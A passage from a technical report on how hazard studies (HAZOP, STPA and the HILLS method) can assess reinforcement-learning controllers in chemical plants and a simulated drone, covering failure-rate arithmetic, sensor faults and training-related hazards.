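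Yokogawa says it is a safety benefit that the plant no longer needs highly experienced operators to control the valves by hand day and night. That is true while the program works, but when it stops, operators have to use a skill they no longer practise. A HAZOP worksheet that lists "operator takes manual control" as a safeguard should also include an action to keep somebody in practice.

### How much a clean record proves

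Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without "model-related problems". In the year after the trial, it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed. It also used about 40 percent less steam than manual control. That saving is measured against the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level (Yokogawa, 2023), not the whole plant's steam.

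Companies seldom publish failures in accounts like these. Yokogawa sells the controller and sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the trial, and one manager from each company had served on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines for evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety. None of this is a reason to disbelieve the results, but "model-related" excludes three events that a HAZOP team would want to know about: a broken transmitter, a lost data link and an operator switching the program off to be safe.

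Even if the record is perfect, it is short compared with the failure rates that safety analysts use. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, then

chance of no failures = exp(−failures per year × years)

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean 35 days | Chance of a clean four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 99% | 67% |
| 0.5 a year | 95% | 14% |
| 1 a year | 91% | 2% |
| 5 a year | 62% | Almost none |

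A controller that failed five times a year would still have had a better than even chance of completing the trial. The four years are much stronger evidence, and make a rate of one failure a year unlikely. But they are too short to show that the rate is as low as the 0.1 failures a year that analysts usually assume for a loop. Showing that at the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 30 years without a failure.

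The calculation also assumes that the controller stayed the same, but Yokogawa replaced the rule with a more stable version in April 2022, soon after the 35-day trial, which therefore tested a rule that the plant no longer uses. The plant's staff have since been working on another version, and can return to the current one if the new one performs poorly. A HAZOP team still needs to know which version it is reviewing and what would trigger another review.

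A constant failure rate also fits broken parts better than it fits errors in training. If a learned rule is wrong only in a rare combination of weather and feed, the error could go unnoticed for years, like the fault in the miswired gas valve.

### From two valves to thirteen

ENEOS Corporation, an oil company in the same group, has larger systems at its Kawasaki refinery, developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reports a two-day run on a butadiene extraction unit. The partners have run that unit continuously with AI since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that a crude oil distillation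 unit followed in January 2024.

| Plant and unit | Reported size | Start of AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, butadiene purification | Two valves | January 2022 |
| Kawasaki, butadiene extraction | 363 sensors used for prediction | Two-day run announced in December 2021; continuous since January 2023 |
| Kawasaki, crude distillation | 930 sensors, 24 key factors, 13 valves | January 2024 |
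| Fadhili, acid gas removal | Several coordinated programs | Announced in October 2025 |

The figure for the butadiene extraction unit comes from Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*. For the crude unit, ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the number of sensors, and Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reports that the system adjusts the 13 valves at the same time. A HAZOP team would have to find out which valves the system moves directly and which it moves through set points.

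The 255 failed combinations counted earlier for four outputs become more than 67 million for 13.

The 930 sensors matter just as much. Anyakora found 0.35 faults a year per temperature measurement, the most reliable of the main kinds. At that rate, the 930 sensors would have about 325 faults a year, or nearly one a day. If modern instruments fail a tenth as often, there would still be a fault about every 11 days. Some of the sensors may not affect the outputs, and many of the faults would be small. But a controller that takes in hundreds of measurements will have at least one wrong much of the time, so the team should ask how its designers tested it with bad readings.

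Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated FKDPP programs from Yokogawa directly control the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such units usually wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heat the solution with steam to drive the gases off. Yokogawa installed the programs in three phases. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power, though the detailed evaluation was still under way.

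Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that engineers tested the programs in a simulator against many disturbances and near the operating limits, and left the plant's interlocks intact. It also describes FKDPP as needing no predefined model. This is true only of the learning method, because the simulator is a model of the plant. If the simulator misrepresents how amine behaves on very hot days, the programs will learn the wrong response to those conditions.

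The actions of coordinated programs can also combine badly, like the fuel and air in the furnace example. If one program slightly cuts the amine flow while another slightly cuts the steam, the unit might let too much hydrogen sulphide through.

Yokogawa has also changed where the learned rule runs. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes the rule running on a separate computer that exchanges data with the plant's main control system over a standard link. As with ABB's predictive controller, losing the link could freeze all the outputs together. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its CENTUM control system that supports AI control as standard and is on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the rule now runs in the field control station, the same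 machine that runs the ordinary loops. Le Fil IA publishes machine-written summaries without human review, so a HAZOP team should confirm this detail with the supplier.

If the report is right, the new version removes the link as a shared cause of failure but adds the station, where a fault could stop the learned rule and its standby loops together unless a second station takes over. Le Fil IA also reports that operators follow the AI block from their usual screen, as they would an ordinary loop. A HAZOP team that sees a block resembling LC-1 is likely to give it LC-1's three entries.

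The new version can also estimate a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. A controller that uses such an estimate could receive a false measurement even when every transmitter is working correctly.

### Commands that are unsafe only at certain times

None of these plant accounts describes a bad output that could be classed as high, low or frozen. In hazard studies, analysts instead ask which outputs would be bad. In STPA, Leveson's method, they first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers, commands and feedback, and ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what might cause unsafe commands and write requirements to prevent them.

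STPA has four types of unsafe command. For each, the table gives an example from the drone study by Senczyszyn and colleagues and an invented one for a valve that supplies steam to heat a distillation column.

| Type | Drone | Steam valve | Nearest entry in the three-state record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Doesn't avoid an obstacle ahead | Stays open when the feed stops | Frozen |
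| Given when harmful | Takes avoiding action with no obstacle there | Opens further when the column is almost dry | High, if it reaches the end of its range |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Avoids the obstacle too late | Opens before liquid covers the heating tubes | None |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Doesn't turn hard enough | Stays further open after the level has recovered | None |

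SHARD's prompts for software cover many of the same failures. STPA analysts also have to state the situation in which the command is unsafe. Opening the steam valve to 70 percent may be right when the column is full but cause serious damage when it is empty, and an entry that lists only the output doesn't show which case applies.

The drone entry in the last row does not fit its type well, because turning too gently is an error of size, not duration. It would fit better as a command that is harmful when given. The classification matters because commands of the wrong size were the main problem in the drone's tests, and a team that took the four types literally could miss them.

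### A drone among trees

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn and colleagues study a neural network that flies a simulated quadcopter carrying a package through a forest. Analysts using ordinary STPA can examine a controller's parts, but a neural network has no separate part for avoiding trees. The researchers therefore divide the task into phases, train the network on the whole task, and test it on each phase separately.

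The drone study begins with the possible losses, which include injury, property damage, a broken drone and a failed delivery. One hazard that could cause them is flying too close to an obstacle, so the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres away. The study then divides the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. After 20 million steps of training, it tests obstacle avoidance by starting the drone at a fixed distance from a tree, with the target on the far side.

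The next steps are to list the unsafe actions and find the conditions that produce them. Senczyszyn and colleagues vary the wind and the arrangement of the trees and record how often the drone gets past them.

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres a second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres a second | 95% |
| 9 metres a second | 55% |
| 18 metres a second | 40% |

The drone's success rate was 90 percent with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The paper attributes the failures mainly to avoiding action that was too weak or too strong. These errors resemble the wrong intermediate outputs that a record of high, low or frozen omits. But this explanation is based on the drone's path, so some motor outputs may still have reached their limits in strong wind.

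From these results, they conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres a second if the obstacles are like those in training. This is too generous, because if the 95 percent success rate comes from 20 flights, as in the trials whose flight paths they show, one of those flights failed in conditions they call safe. Even if all 20 had succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

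The drone also broke the 0.25-metre rule during the windless flights that counted as successes. It reached its target every time, so a test that checked only whether it arrived would have missed these breaches, which the team defined as hazardous states. A process controller could likewise make good product while the pressure repeatedly exceeded its limit. A HAZOP team reviewing a trial like the one at Yokkaichi should therefore ask how close each variable came to its limits, as well as whether the product met its specification.

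The last step is to correct the training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results for a later paper, so they haven't yet shown that retraining removes the weaknesses their method found. They also acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find every dangerous scenario, and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulator can't reproduce.

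Their full list of disturbances includes noisy or delayed sensors, a partly blocked view, slow or noisy motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles. It leaves out sensors stuck at one value and motors stuck at full power or off, which HAZOP teams list by habit. A team testing a learned controller would benefit from combining the two lists.

Testing every combination of those eight disturbances would take far too long. Five levels of each would give 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, and at 20 flights per combination a team would need about 7.8 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues sensibly propose concentrating on the critical regions, but somebody has to decide beforehand which regions those are.

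### The same kind of test on a column

Some arithmetic shows what such a test might reveal about a process controller. Suppose a column needs 100 units of heat to keep its level steady. Waste heat normally supplies 60, and each percentage point of steam valve opening adds one more. Training has produced this simple rule:

steam valve opening = 100 − waste heat reading + 2 × level error

where the level error is the number of points by which the level is above its target. Normally the valve is 40 percent open and the level is on target. If there is too little heat, less liquid boils off and the level rises until the rule has opened the valve far enough.

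| Test | Steam valve | Level settles | Entry in the three-state record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat falls to 40, but its reading sticks at 60 | Settles at 60% | 10 points high | None |
| Waste heat reading drops to zero | Goes to 100%, then settles at 40% | 30 points low | High, but only at first |
| Dirt in the heater cuts the effect of steam by a fifth | Settles at 50% | 5 points high | None |
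| Cold weather raises the heat needed to 130 | Settles at 70% | 15 points high | None |

The first two tests are sensor faults, the third is a change in the plant, and the last is an unfamiliar condition. In all four, the valve settles at an opening that balances the heat, so an engineer who looked only at the output would see nothing wrong. But the level has moved, and in three of the tests it is outside the range that the Yokkaichi staff describe for their controller, which is 5 percent either side of target.

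The level stays off target because this rule has no integral action. An ordinary controller with integral action would have ended at the same valve openings but brought the level back to target. Bloor and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself guarantee a return to the set point, so a team should ask whether the rule, or a loop beneath it, removes lasting errors. A real neural network could also behave much less smoothly than this straight-line rule once conditions went beyond its training, so these invented numbers are probably better than the results of a real test would be.

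### Guide words for the training

These tests and STPA's four types concern what a controller does, but a HAZOP team also needs to know why it might do it. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called HILLS, which extends HAZOP's guide words to how engineers build the learned part.

A HILLS team works at three levels. At the system level, it reviews the sensors, the data links and the learned component, much as in an ordinary HAZOP. At the next level, the nodes are the steps in building the component, such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing training settings. At the lowest level, the nodes are groups of layers in the neural network.

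Some of the old guide words take on new meanings. "Less" can refer to too little data, and "part of" to an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also add five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" and "perturbed". They use "incapable" for data that nobody can label and "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition network to find its dock. At the system level, "no action" leads to an erratic path, and one cause is missing sensor data. Their remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the next level, "wrong label" means a person mislabelled the training pictures, so the network recognises objects poorly. They call this a latent hazard because it can't cause an accident until the vehicle acts on it.

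Poor recognition corresponds roughly to a bad measurement in a control loop. Although the vehicle's designers also used reinforcement learning to plan its movements, Qi and colleagues analysed only the part that sees. Their study is therefore further from a plant controller than the drone study is, but their guide words transfer easily. A team reviewing a learned controller for a distillation column might write these rows, which are invented:

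| Node | Deviation | Latent hazard | Possible result on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating records | Less data from rainstorms | Rule has rarely met a sudden drop in air temperature | Corrects the steam too slowly in a storm |
| Simulator | Part of the operation missing | Rule has never met an empty column | Unpredictable outputs at start-up |
| Training reward | Wrong weight on steam | Rule puts saving steam above a steady level | Level wanders towards its limit |
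| Installation | Wrong version loaded | Rule suits equipment that the plant has since replaced | Ordinary but wrong outputs |

The three-state record has no entry for any of these causes, because in each one the equipment works and the controller applies its rule correctly. The record also doesn't cover "perturbed", since its entries don't distinguish an accidental fault from sabotage. HILLS is weaker on the outputs themselves, because "wrong" covers every bad value and so gives a team less help than "high", "low" or "too late" in imagining what a valve might do.

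The top level of Qi and colleagues' method largely follows conventional HAZOP, so their claim that machine learning makes conventional HAZOP obsolete goes too far. Their evidence is a single case study of a method they designed, and they leave important parts of it unfinished. For example, they suggest connecting causes at different levels with a network of probabilities, but they fill it with illustrative numbers and say that using it in practice is still an open challenge.

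They also assume that a hazard is easier to deal with at the system level than inside the network, so a team can stop once it finds an adequate system-level remedy. For the column, an independent trip that shuts off the heat when the liquid level is low might let the team skip examining the network's layers. If the remedy depends on an operator noticing that something is wrong, as it partly did at Yokkaichi, the team has much more reason to ask what the rule learned, and from which data.
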